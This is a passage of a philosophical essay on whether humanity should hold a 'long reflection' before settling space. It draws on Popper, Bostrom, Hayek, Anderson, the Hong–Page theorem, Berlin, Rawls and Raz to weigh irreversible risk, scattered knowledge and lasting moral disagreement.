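Popper recommended steps that people can reverse. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error can't work for threats to humanity's survival, because people would have no chance to learn from the error. He thought people must instead anticipate and prevent such threats, and accept the moral and economic drawbacks of doing so. He added that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major threat.

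Suppose that humanity makes a series of risky choices, such as developing a new weapon or launching settlers with strange values, and that each has a 1% chance of causing an error from which nobody can recover. The chance of surviving 69 such choices is slightly below a half, and the chance of surviving 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A 99% success rate would be excellent in ordinary trial and error, where people can learn from the one failure, but here that failure would end the series.

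People would also find it hard to learn how much danger they were in. Ord told Fitch that measuring a 1% risk properly might take at least 1,000 opportunities and ten bad outcomes. If each opportunity carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving all 1,000. If it did survive, it would have seen 1,000 successes, as it probably would if the true risk were one in a million. A disaster with no survivors also couldn't lead to reform in the way Ord said disasters do, by showing people how bad things have become and so creating the political will for change.

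This is a strong reply, but it doesn't refute Popper, who defended experiments because he thought mistakes would be small and people could correct them. An experiment with a 1% chance of ending civilisation fails his test. His reasoning even gives some support to the weak version of the long reflection. Deutsch makes a similar allowance in *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), an essay for *Nautilus*. He writes that where mistakes kill, people should make them in theory or in the laboratory whenever they can, although someone facing an imminent attack may not have that option.

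The 37% figure also depends on the assumption that people learn nothing between trials, which Popper and Deutsch would dispute. If people learned enough from near misses and smaller mistakes to cut the risk by a tenth each time, their chance of survival would be about 90%, as in Ord's arithmetic for existential security. Whether that is realistic depends on the danger. Engineers can learn a lot about reactor safety from minor accidents, but it is less clear what minor accident would teach people about locking in the wrong values across a galaxy.

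### When the authority makes the error

The Popperian answer is that an authority with the power to stop dangerous trials can also make an irreversible error. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an entry in a contest for criticisms of effective altruism, makes this argument against a 2019 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He considers worldwide surveillance and a global authority as protection. The essay replies that states have caused most of the worst man-made catastrophes, and that a world state might massacre its opponents or hold back progress to stay in power. If it misjudged a technology, the mistake could last for a very long time, because no independent organisation would be left to work on a remedy.

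Two commenters on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* said that it overstated how far Bostrom was recommending surveillance rather than analysing it. One of them added that strong controls could be temporary and cover only particular activities. The same commenter disputed the essay's claim that faster invention is safer because it produces remedies sooner, arguing that a remedy has to reach everybody, while a weapon may need only one user. The author replied that when many people decide separately, their different choices hedge against each other's mistakes.

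Whether separate decisions are safer depends on how far a mistake spreads. Suppose that ten societies each have a 10% chance of making a terrible error, independently of one another. If each error ruins only the society that makes it, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If any single error ruins everybody, the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. One authority that decided for all ten, and was no wiser than they were, would have a 10% chance of ruining everybody in either case.

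An engineered plague belongs in the second group. A foolish constitution or a miserable religion usually belongs in the first, because the neighbours can see what happened and choose differently. Settling the galaxy could belong in either. If settlers can defend their own star systems, a colony with terrible values mostly harms its own people, but if the first settlers to leave can seize everything, their mistakes affect everyone. Much of the disagreement over the long reflection depends on which of these is true, and moral philosophy can't answer that question.

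Trial and error also works badly when the victims of a mistake can't complain. Popper relied on sufferers to report what was wrong, but animals and people not yet born can't do this. Open societies have sometimes corrected such mistakes, but usually because someone argued on the victims' behalf. In these cases, a period of careful moral inquiry might well reveal errors that Popper's method would miss.

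Ord conceded to Fitch that institutions that must never fail may overreach, and may reduce humanity's potential without anybody noticing. The harm from excessive precaution is usually harder to see than a disaster, because nobody misses a cure that a ban kept from being invented. By Ord's own definition, a protective authority that nobody could remove would itself be an existential risk. *The precipice* suggests that a culture of rigorous debate may help to prevent that outcome, because truth then has more influence on which ideas spread.

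Piecemeal reform and a list of irreversible acts can both miss a lock-in that happens gradually. Suppose that every country, one at a time, adopts the same school curriculum because matching its neighbours is convenient. Any country could reverse its decision in the first few years, so no single step would look dangerous to a piecemeal reformer or appear on the list. A century later, there might be nobody left who had learned a different curriculum.

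## Knowledge that no central deliberation can collect, from Hayek (1945)

Popper thought that central planners would lose the means of finding out whether their plan was working. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that they wouldn't know enough to draw up a good plan in the first place. Hayek was writing about planned economies, but an inquiry into what is valuable could have the same problem if much of what people know about how to live never reaches the people conducting the inquiry.

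### Hayek's tin

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no society can find the best use for its resources by logic alone, as a single mind could if it knew everybody's preferences and every available resource. That knowledge exists only in pieces, often contradictory ones, spread among a great many people.

Hayek granted that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but he thought they would miss knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, may make a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half-empty. Facts like this soon go out of date, and they don't show up in statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality or location.

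Hayek thought that prices let people use this knowledge without anyone collecting it. In his example, tin becomes scarce, either because a source of supply has disappeared or because somebody has found a new use for the metal. Most users of tin don't need to know the cause, only that they should use less.

Suppose tin costs $20 a kilogram. A toy maker would switch to another metal if the price rose above $22, a canning company above $30, and an electronics firm above $60. A mine closes and the price rises to $25. The toy maker switches, which leaves more tin for the two firms that would find it harder to replace. Her orders push up the price of the other metal, so its other buyers use less of it. The higher tin price may also lead somebody to reopen an old mine that is now profitable. A planning board would have needed all three firms' figures to get the same result.

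The 1945 article mostly explains how prices pass on facts that somebody already knows. Hayek went further in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (translated 2002), arguing that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise remain unknown. Similarly, nobody would hold a race if they already knew who would win. The toy maker may not have looked for a substitute until tin became expensive. If so, even she couldn't have told the board about her $22 limit before then.

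Hayek admitted that nobody can test this claim directly. To measure what share of the discoverable facts competition had found, an observer would already have to know them all. He relied instead on comparing societies that use competition with societies that don't, and he thought the historical evidence clearly favoured competition.

The lecture also contrasts organisations, whose members all serve one ranking of goals, with markets, where people can cooperate while disagreeing about what matters. If the long reflection ended in a single best future for everybody to work towards, humanity would become more like an organisation in this respect.

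### Knowledge that people can't write down

Better communications would not fully solve Hayek's problem, even if they let everyone contribute, because people can only send in what they can put into words.

In his 1947 essay *Rationalism in Politics*, the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished between technical knowledge, which people can set out as rules, and practical knowledge, which exists only in use. A cookery book contains technical knowledge, but someone who has read many of them and never worked in a kitchen won't cook well. Oakeshott complained that many people in politics recognise only technical knowledge. He also had some doubts about Hayek, remarking that a plan to resist all planning belongs to the same style of politics as the plans it resists.

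The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called knowledge "tacit" if people use it but cannot fully put it into words. "We can know more than we can tell", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). For instance, people can pick out a familiar face from a huge crowd but can't explain how.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott described what can happen when officials override local know-how. German foresters replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which were easier to count and harvest. The first crop did very well, but the second did much worse, partly because clearing away the undergrowth and dead wood had harmed the soil. The trees took most of a human lifetime to mature, so the mistake took that long to become evident. Scott thought large companies could be as bad as governments in this way, so his argument isn't simply a case for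 markets.

### Whether moral knowledge is like this

Hayek said that the problem of scattered knowledge also arises with language and most of culture. Some moral knowledge also seems to be scattered and tacit. A hospice nurse may be able to tell when a dying man wants to hear the truth, but be unable to explain how in a way that a committee could use. Oakeshott thought people learn how to behave much as they learn their native language, by living among others who already know how. He worried about societies that keep stopping to check their habits against an ideal.

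But a long reflection would address more general questions than what to tell each patient, such as how much animal suffering matters or whether a larger population is better than a happier one. Its defenders can cite Hayek himself, who wrote that competition uncovers temporary, local facts, while science looks for general and lasting ones. If there are moral truths of the kind Ord and MacAskill hope for, they would presumably be general and lasting too, so they wouldn't go out of date during the reflection.

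A critic can reply that nobody directs science from the centre either. Polanyi compared scientists to people working on a jigsaw puzzle in full view of one another, each watching for a gap they can fill once the latest piece is in place. They would go more slowly if each took a share of the pieces away and reported to a chief. This seems right, but it is an argument against putting someone in charge of the reflection, and MacAskill could accept it without giving up much.

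### Anderson on the abolition of slavery

The critics' case would be stronger if people had learned something about morality by acting that they could not have learned by arguing. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks the abolition of slavery is an example. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), she holds that challenges to existing moral and legal rules, which she calls contention, played a critical role in moral learning. These challenges can take the form of argument, lawsuit, protest or revolution.

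Part of her evidence is that intelligent opponents of slavery reasoned badly about it. The French philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately but favoured freeing slaves so slowly that most would have remained enslaved for decades. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* recounts that Condorcet accepted the principle of universal human rights but imagined that freed slaves would form mobs and take revenge on their former owners. His principle was right, but he lacked contact with the people whose behaviour he was imagining.

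Slaveholders in the American South claimed that slaves were better off than northern wage workers. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping north, while free workers did not go south to become slaves. She also argues that people often deliberate carefully, act, and then regret it, and that thought experiments are even less reliable because nobody expects to live with the outcome.

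The British campaign against the slave trade combined argument with political and economic pressure. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes its pamphlets, its petitions to Parliament and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. A conservative backlash to the French Revolution delayed the campaign, but Britain abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, also treats the labour systems that replaced slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as experiments in living. White observers saw freed people refusing to work long hours and concluded that they weren't fit for freedom. The freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families, and did not want to work for a master again. People can draw opposite lessons from the same experiment, so Anderson wants everyone affected to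 help interpret it.

Tam agrees that abolition was moral progress but doubts that contention by the oppressed explains the British case. Most campaigners in Britain were white, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano were a small minority. Tam also argues that the British public already knew that slavery was wrong. On this account, the change between 1787 and 1807 came from abolitionists persuading people that the trade disgraced the nation.

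If Tam is right, the British campaign is poor evidence that people discover moral truths through practice. It also gives little support to relying on a seminar, because further proof that slavery was wrong wouldn't have moved people who already believed it. The escapes from the South are better evidence for Anderson, since they bore directly on a question still in dispute.

Another difficulty is that contention usually failed. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, the historian Christopher Brown argues that slaves rebelled in many civilisations, but no lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery arose until the British one. He concludes that abolition was not inevitable. If so, people can witness resistance to a practice for thousands of years without learning that it is wrong. A defender of the long reflection might well see this as a reason for more time.

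### Values have no prices

Hayek's mechanism needs a signal. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and a firm that carries on as before loses money. Nothing similar happens when a society has the wrong values. Slaveholders made fortunes, and customers could not tell from the price of sugar what was wrong with how plantations produced it.

Migration may be the nearest equivalent, as Anderson's example of the escapes suggests, and MacAskill wants free movement between cultures for much the same reason. But migrants' choices show what they expect to be good for themselves. Europeans went to the Caribbean hoping to get rich from slave labour, so a count of willing arrivals would have made those islands look attractive. The slaves hadn't chosen to come and mostly couldn't leave. Migration is therefore a poor test of how a society treats people who aren't free to leave, though it is a reasonable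 test for those who are.

Another possible signal is survival. In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), Hayek argued that moral rules about property and honest dealing spread because the groups that followed them grew, often without anyone understanding why the rules worked. That may explain how the rules spread, but it doesn't show that they were right, since slavery spread too. A set of values can prevail because its followers have more children or better weapons, and an early race to settle the galaxy might reward those advantages.

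Anderson doesn't treat a social movement's success as proof of moral learning. In *Interview by Simon Cushing*, Anderson (2014) says that social movements are not progressive in themselves, and asks what distinguishes those that lead to moral learning. She suggests checking whether a movement counteracts the biases of powerful people. In the Prindle interview, she compares counteracting these biases to blinding in a drug trial, which makes the results more reliable but doesn't guarantee that they are true.

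This is a sensible test, and more modest than the claim that open societies find out what is right. But like Popper's piecemeal reform, it works badly for animals and future people, who can't protest.

### The Hong–Page theorem

Some supporters of democracy have looked for a mathematical reason to prefer many minds to a few expert ones. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It gives conditions under which a random group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individuals.

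*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four options, *a* to *d*, and three people, here called Ann, Bob and Cat. The table shows where each person moves from each option.

| Option | Value | Ann | Bob | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1/4 | *b* | *a* | *b* |
| *b* | 1/2 | *b* | *c* | *b* |
| *c* | 3/4 | *d* | *c* | *c* |
| *d* | 1 | *d* | *d* | *d* |

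If they start from each option equally often, Ann achieves an average value of 0.75 and Bob and Cat achieve 0.69 each, so Ann is the best individual. But ten copies of Ann starting from *a* would all get stuck at *b*. Ann and Bob together always reach *d*, because Ann moves from *a* to *b*, Bob moves from *b* to *c*, and Ann moves from *c* to *d*.

The theorem concerns a very large crowd in which every type of person appears many times. The ten best individuals would all be copies of Ann. If the three types are equally common, ten people chosen at random would include at least one Ann and one Bob about 96.5% of the time, and a group with both always finds the best option. As the random group gets larger, the probability that it includes every type needed to find the best option approaches 1.

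Several conditions make this work:

- Everyone values the options in the same way, and exactly one option is best.
- Nobody ever makes things worse, but every individual gets stuck somewhere.
- Wherever the group might get stuck, somebody among the available types can move it on.
- One type of person is better on average than all the others, and there are unlimited copies of each type.
- People take turns improving on the current option until nobody can improve it further.

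The copies matter because if the expert panel's members had to use different methods, a panel of three would be Ann, Bob and Cat, and it would also always reach *d*.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in a 2014 paper subtitled "An Example of the Misuse of Mathematics in the Social Sciences". She showed that it was false as stated, because Hong and Page had not ruled out two options having the same value. People could then move between equally good options without ever reaching the best one. This is easy to fix, but she argued that the corrected theorem is trivial. Roughly, the theorem is that a group that always contains someone who can make the next improvement will do better than many copies of one person who gets stuck. Thompson also thought that Hong and Page's computer simulations showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer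 disputed this in 2019.

Romaniega makes the same criticism of the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who uses the theorem to argue that democracies make better decisions. He still considers diversity useful, but objects to presenting the theorem as proof of diversity's political value.

For the long reflection, the most serious problem is the condition that everyone values the options in the same way. Two people who disagree about whether freedom matters more than happiness disagree about the value column of the table, so what Bob considers progress from *b* to *c* may look to Ann like a step backwards. The theorem assumes that the group already has the thing a moral inquiry is supposed to find. (Gerald Gaus, a political philosopher, later put Hong and Page's model to a different use, in an argument about ideal societies.)

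Even if the theorem applied, it would help in choosing a council's members but give no reason to do without a council. Diversity also isn't always more important than ability. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, reports earlier findings that diversity matters more when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. It isn't obvious which kind of task moral philosophy resembles.

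### A council or a whole society

Hayek's argument is strongest against a long reflection run by a council or something like a permanent philosophy seminar. The members could read everything others had written down, but they would miss tacit knowledge and anything people would have learned only by trying it. They would also be unrepresentative. Anderson notes that philosophers occupy a tiny niche in society, which makes them poor judges of what others could accept. A more varied membership would help with that, but it wouldn't supply knowledge that nobody had yet discovered. Cleverer advisers might not supply it either, and Goldstein and Salib extend Hayek's argument to AI planners.

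The argument is much weaker against the public conversation Ord described to Fitch, which could draw on what people learned from raising children, running businesses, joining religions and protesting against things they disliked. A society that held such a conversation might learn about value in the ways Hayek and Anderson recommend.

There is still the question of how closely connected the participants should be. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated groups in which people had different knowledge. In the long run, groups did best when people were near others who knew similar things, because this preserved more variety across the network. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* cites other work in which less connected groups did better on complex tasks. These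 models have built-in right answers, so they are only suggestive for ethics, but they give some reason to prefer many partly separate communities to MacAskill's image of ten billion people working on one research project.

Spreading the reflection through society wouldn't fully avoid the problem of collecting knowledge, because somebody would have to decide when humanity was confident enough to act. A worldwide vote would record which option each person preferred, but leave out nearly everything they had learned in reaching that preference. How much this matters depends on what the vote was about. If it were to choose a single plan for the galaxy, the planners would need much of the missing knowledge. If each new settlement could instead choose its own way of life and change it later, most of that knowledge could stay with the people who had it.

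## Lasting moral disagreement and public justification, from Berlin (1958) to Rawls (1993)

Even if people could pool all the scattered knowledge that interested Hayek, they might still disagree about what to do with it. The liberal philosophers Isaiah Berlin and John Rawls both expected moral disagreement to last. Berlin thought that good things conflict in ways that no amount of thinking can resolve. Rawls thought that reasonable people living in freedom would keep disagreeing whether or not there was a correct answer.

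Berlin's claim and Rawls's claim could each be true without the other. If there is one true ranking of all possible futures, but the arguments for it are so hard to weigh that people never agree on it, then Rawls is right and Berlin is wrong. If liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure, and everybody comes to accept this, then Berlin is right and people have agreed on a deep question about value, which Rawls didn't expect. If Berlin is right, the long reflection has no final answer to find. If only Rawls is right, there may be an answer, but the people who find it won't be able to convince everyone else.

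### Berlin on goods that conflict

Berlin (1969) begins *Two Concepts of Liberty*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in 1958, by imagining that people agreed about the ends of life. Only questions about means would remain, and experts or machines could settle those, as engineers settle their arguments. Berlin considered this utopian. If the long reflection had found a final answer, Ord's third phase would look roughly like this imagined world.

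The lecture ends with an attack on the belief that all good things must fit together. Berlin argued that in ordinary life people have to choose between equally ultimate ends, and that they lose something whichever they choose. More equality can mean less liberty, and justice can conflict with generosity. He denied that people could find the highest value by consulting a single scale, as if a slide rule could make moral decisions. He thought that even wholly good and rational people with perfectly clear ideas could not reach answers with certainty.

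The table gives three imaginary futures marks out of ten.

| Future | Liberty | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

C is worse than A and B, because it has less of both goods. Whether A is better than B depends on how much liberty counts. If liberty has a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and equality has the rest, A scores 4 + 5*w* and B scores 8 − 3*w*, so A is better if *w* is more than one half. On Berlin's view, no value of *w* is the correct one. (He would probably also doubt that anyone could give liberty a mark out of ten.)

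The legal philosopher and value pluralist Joseph Raz had a test for telling this situation from a tie. If A and B were equally good, raising A's liberty from 9 to 9.1 would make A better than B. If the improved A is still neither better nor worse than B, then A and B weren't equal, and they have no common measure.

If Berlin is right, a long reflection could still do a lot of good by ruling out futures like C. But humanity would then have to choose between A and B, because there would be no fact about which was better. Moral philosophers may be good at discovering such facts, if anyone is, but it is hard to see why they should have more say than other people when there is no fact to discover.

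I doubt Berlin proved his case, though he called the belief in a single formula "demonstrably false".

 

Berlin showed that people can't have everything at once, which a utilitarian already accepts. She would say that liberty and equality matter only because they make lives go better, and that their effects on well-being determine the value of *w*. Berlin answers that this misdescribes the choices people face. His answer is plausible but not a proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Berlin finds many ambiguities in his account of pluralism. People could investigate whether he was right during the long reflection, as long as nobody assumed at the start that it would end in a single answer.

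Berlin also thought believing in a final harmony was dangerous, because any sacrifice of freedom would seem justified if it brought that harmony nearer. As with Popper's warning about blueprints, this danger would arise mainly at the end of the reflection, if it had made people sure of an answer.

### Rawls on reasonable disagreement

In *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993, Rawls (2005) starts from the variety of religions and philosophies in modern democracies. He calls a doctrine comprehensive if it covers what is valuable in life, what sort of person to be and much else, as Catholicism and utilitarianism do. "Reasonable pluralism" is his term for the lasting disagreement about such things that free institutions produce among reasonable people. He didn't attribute this disagreement to stupidity or selfishness, or think it showed that there was no truth to find.

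Rawls explained the disagreement by the "burdens of judgment", the ordinary difficulties of thinking well about hard questions. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists six:

- Evidence is often complicated and conflicting.
- People who agree on which considerations matter may disagree about how much each one matters.
- Concepts are vague, so hard cases call for judgement.
- People's experience of life affects how they weigh evidence and values.
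- There are often different kinds of moral consideration on both sides, which makes an overall verdict difficult.
- Any institution has room for only some values, so people have to leave out things they care about.

Rawls inferred that only an oppressive state could keep a whole society committed to one comprehensive doctrine, and he called this the "fact of oppression". His main example was medieval Europe, where he thought the Church needed the Inquisition to preserve a shared faith. He expected the same of secular doctrines, and thought that even a society united in utilitarianism would need oppressive sanctions to stay united.

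This is a bold generalisation from a limited period of history. Many small societies have shared a religion without needing an inquisition, although their members usually knew of few alternatives. Nobody has seen a large, free society agree on a comprehensive doctrine, so it is unknown whether maintaining that agreement would take force.

### Agreeing on the rules

Rawls proposed instead that people could agree on basic political rules while disagreeing about nearly everything else. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks faith has to be voluntary, and a follower of Mill because he thinks people develop by choosing for themselves. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. It is more stable than a truce because each side would keep supporting the rules even if it became strong enough to break them.

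Public reason is the requirement that people justify political power with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Rawls applied it to constitutional essentials, such as who may vote, and to matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of income. In his example, the theologian Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but nobody could reasonably expect Servetus to accept Calvin's reasons as a free and equal citizen.

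Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy applies the same idea to a whole constitution. It holds that political power is fully proper only under a constitution whose essentials all free and equal citizens may reasonably be expected to endorse. Citizens don't have to endorse every law. Rawls thought a majority's decision binds even those who would have preferred something else, provided that officials and citizens have argued and voted in accordance with public reason.

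In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, Gerald Gaus explains why this principle rules out basing a constitution on one doctrine. Suppose that two citizens, Alpha and Beta, hold reasonable doctrines that contradict each other. Nobody can reasonably expect Alpha to endorse Beta's doctrine, so nobody can reasonably expect him to endorse a constitution whose justification depends on it. Every comprehensive doctrine has reasonable opponents like Alpha, so none can be the basis of a constitution.

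These restrictions would not apply to the debates of the long reflection, because Rawls exempted universities, churches and the rest of what he called the background culture. They would apply once governments wanted to act. Suppose that after 5,000 years most philosophers concluded that pleasure was the only thing of value. Officials who followed Rawls could mention this conclusion, but they would also have to give reasons for their policy that people who rejected the conclusion could accept. Those reasons might be enough to justify the policy without the philosophers' conclusion.

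### An argument against the long reflection

Rawls didn't write about the long reflection, but his view supports an argument against it:

1. People who can think and speak freely will always disagree about what is most valuable.
2. If humanity waits for agreement before it acts, it will therefore either wait for ever or reach agreement by force.
3. If humanity acts without agreement, it will exercise power over everyone on the basis of a doctrine that some reasonable people reject.
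4. Exercising power on that basis is illegitimate.
5. So the long reflection will never end, or will end by force, or will end illegitimately.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but all four premises are open to question.

### Whether more time would bring agreement

Rawls's evidence for lasting disagreement comes from a few centuries of partly free institutions. He sometimes called pluralism permanent, but in the introduction to *Political Liberalism* he wrote only that nobody should expect agreement "in the foreseeable future", which is much shorter than the ten thousand years a long reflection might last. He also granted that honest inquiry seems to lead to agreement in natural science, at least in the long run. Some moral disputes have largely ended too. For example, hardly anyone now defends slavery in public.

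In *Political Liberalism*, a review of Rawls's book, the political philosopher Michael Sandel (1994) argues that people can't know whether they can reason their way to agreement on a moral controversy until they try. This comes close to an argument for holding a long reflection. But people still wouldn't know when to stop trying, because those involved can hardly tell a dispute that will never end from one that needs another thousand years.

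More time would ease some of the burdens of judgment, because people could gather evidence and sharpen vague concepts. But they would still have different experiences of life, and the cultural diversity that MacAskill wants would make those experiences more varied. That diversity might improve the inquiry but also make agreement less likely. Each new generation would also have to find the arguments convincing for itself. MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse have since come to doubt that moral views would converge.

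People could come to agree without reasoning well. Suppose 100 societies occasionally copy each other's values at random, and 30 of them start out with a certain view. Eventually all 100 will hold the same view, and there is a 30% chance that it will be this one, however bad it is. Anyone who treats convergence as a sign of truth, as MacAskill is inclined to, would need to know how the convergence came about.

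Disagreement also affects how confident people should be, and Ord makes confidence about the general direction the condition for acting. If a third of the most careful thinkers still reject a conclusion after 10,000 years, perhaps the other two thirds should be less sure of it. *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence* argues that political liberals have good reasons to take no position on how disagreement between equally competent people affects the justification of their beliefs. Rawls could leave that question open because his theory doesn't cover how sure citizens should be of their own doctrines. An advocate of the long reflection has to answer it to say when the reflection is over.

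The claim that free people will always disagree is probably too strong, but the long reflection would face nearly as serious a problem if substantial disagreement remained when people wanted to act.

### Acting with only partial agreement

Defenders could also say that humanity doesn't have to wait for agreement on everything. People might reach an overlapping consensus on what to rule out, such as futures full of torture, or on a constitution that lets societies develop differently. Humanity could then act without waiting endlessly or imposing one comprehensive doctrine. This is close to the "liberal diversity of futures" that Ord described to Fitch as one possible outcome. Space also has more room than any single institution, so people might have to give up fewer of their values.

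But a decision to let everyone choose is not neutral on every question. Sandel gives the example of the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas argued that people were bound to disagree about slavery, so national policy should take no side and each territory should decide. Lincoln replied that this made sense only to someone who saw nothing wrong with slavery. Sandel argues that whether it is reasonable to set aside a grave moral question depends partly on which answer is true.

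A galactic constitution that let each star system make its own rules would take Douglas's position on every question it left open. It would surely ban slavery, which Rawls thought nobody could justify to free and equal citizens. The harder cases are practices that reasonable people still dispute, such as our treatment of animals. If one of these is as bad as slavery, letting each system decide could allow an enormous amount of harm. This is a good reason to think carefully before settlement begins, even if we expect to end without full agreement.

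Waiting would also need a justification, because a ban on space settlement would use power over people who wanted to leave. Rawls might accept one, since people of many faiths could see a reason to stop a few settlers from deciding everyone's future. The ban would be especially hard on a religious group who believed that God had called them to the stars, but neutrality, as most liberals understand it, limits the reasons the state can give for its laws and doesn't require those laws to affect everyone equally. A ban "until we know more" would become harder to justify to that group as the centuries passed, and very hard if nobody expected the inquiry to finish.

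### Raz and the rejection of neutrality

Raz denied that legitimacy depends on agreement. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that a government normally has authority over people if they will act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. He also rejected neutrality, the principle that the state should not act on the view that one conception of the good life is better than another, and defended perfectionism, which allows governments to encourage good ways of life and discourage bad ones.

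Perfectionism could support the long reflection. If thousands of years of careful thought produced moral guidance that was better than people's own judgement, the guidance might have authority even over those who rejected it. But they would reject it because they thought it was wrong, and perfectionism doesn't give them a way to check. False prophets have also promised better moral guidance.

*Toleration and the character of pluralism* traces the dispute partly to what Raz and Rawls expected of people. Raz thought that toleration is the most that can be expected of people in a pluralist society, so principles that go further must rest on a true moral theory. Rawls hoped that people would come to share more than toleration.

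The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes a dilemma that Raz posed for Rawls in 1990. If "reasonable" people are those who accept well-founded principles, their acceptance adds nothing to the fact that the principles are well founded. If the principles have to win over people as they are, some people may not be persuaded. Defenders of the long reflection would face this dilemma if they said that everyone would accept its conclusions after enough thought, because that doesn't answer people who have thought about it and still disagree. Defenders can at least say that the plan gives real people time to think, instead of assuming what those people would decide.

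Raz's rejection of neutrality would not commit him to a single plan for the future, and he would probably have been appalled by a galaxy with one officially best way of life. He thought that there are many good and incompatible ways of life, and that people need a range of worthwhile options to live autonomously. He also thought that governments should promote good lives mostly without coercion.

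### Disagreement about justice

Rawls's critics have also pointed out that people disagree about justice as well as about the good life. Their asymmetry objection is that Rawls lets the state act on contested views of justice but not on contested views of the good. Sandel cites disputes over affirmative action, health care and taxes, and argues that some of these are disagreements about basic principles. Rawls thought economic inequalities were unjust unless they benefited the worst-off. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick denied that the state may redistribute income to achieve this. Rawls could reply that the libertarians would lose the argument on due reflection, but Sandel asks why reflection couldn't then also settle some arguments about the good.

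By 1997, Rawls was stressing that there is a family of reasonable liberal conceptions of justice, and that citizens would differ over which was best. Gaus thinks the disagreement is deeper, and that reasonable people disagree about most of politics and agree on only a few, very abstract points.

The political philosopher Jonathan Quong accepts that people reasonably disagree about justice. *The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* notes that he gives abortion as an example. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Quong answers the asymmetry objection by distinguishing two kinds of disagreement. In a justificatory disagreement, people share some basic premises but draw different conclusions from them. In a foundational disagreement, they share no premises that could settle the matter. Quong holds that disagreements about justice among reasonable citizens are justificatory, because these citizens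 all accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. The losers can therefore see that the winners acted on the kind of reasons that both sides accept. Disagreements about the good life, such as one between a monk and a hedonist, may be foundational.

*The Asymmetry Objection Rides Again* disputes this solution. One reason is that Quong's citizens share premises about justice partly because he defines "reasonable" people as those who accept them. Some disputes about the good also start from common ground. Two people might agree that happiness and knowledge both matter and disagree only about how much knowledge is worth. If shared premises are enough to make a decision legitimate, a government could sometimes take a side in that dispute too.

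The asymmetry objection weakens the case against the long reflection. If reasonable disagreement makes it illegitimate to act, then most governments act illegitimately whenever they set a tax rate. If it doesn't, humanity might be entitled to act on a contested view of the good after a fair debate. However, a decision about the future of the galaxy may be impossible to reverse, unlike a tax rate, which the losing side can try to change at the next election. It therefore seems reasonable to ask for much wider agreement before making such a decision.

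### From one society to the whole world

Rawls designed his principles for the constitution of a single democratic society, which he said people enter only by birth and leave only by death. A long reflection would involve the whole world, including countries whose citizens don't think of one another as free and equal.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls imagined representatives of whole peoples, not of individuals, agreeing on principles for relations between countries, such as keeping treaties, respecting each other's independence and honouring human rights. He wanted liberal peoples to tolerate "decent" ones, which may have an official religion and no elections, so long as they respect basic human rights, consult their members and don't attack anyone. Following Immanuel Kant, he rejected world government, which he thought would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by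 civil strife. Critics such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge think he should have applied his principles of justice to individuals everywhere.

On Rawls's approach, a limited wait might be acceptable as a treaty. A liberal democracy and a decent religious state could sign a treaty to postpone interstellar settlement without agreeing on why the future matters, much as rival countries sign arms-control agreements. They could hardly agree on a single best future, because they would have even less in common than the citizens of one democracy.

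The treaty would still have to deal with a country that refused to sign and started building settlement ships. Rawls allowed peoples to go to war in self-defence, or in grave cases to protect human rights. Launching a peaceful settlement ship doesn't obviously count as an attack on anyone, unless its passengers' descendants could one day take over everything within reach.

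## Fixing procedures without fixing outcomes in constitutional theory (1979 to today)

A treaty to postpone settlement would need rules for ending the postponement. Its drafters might hope to fix only those rules and let whoever is alive when the postponement ends decide what humanity should do next. Founders attempt something similar when they write a national constitution. Theorists have argued for decades about whether founders can fix a procedure for later generations without also biasing what those generations decide.

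### Ulysses at the mast

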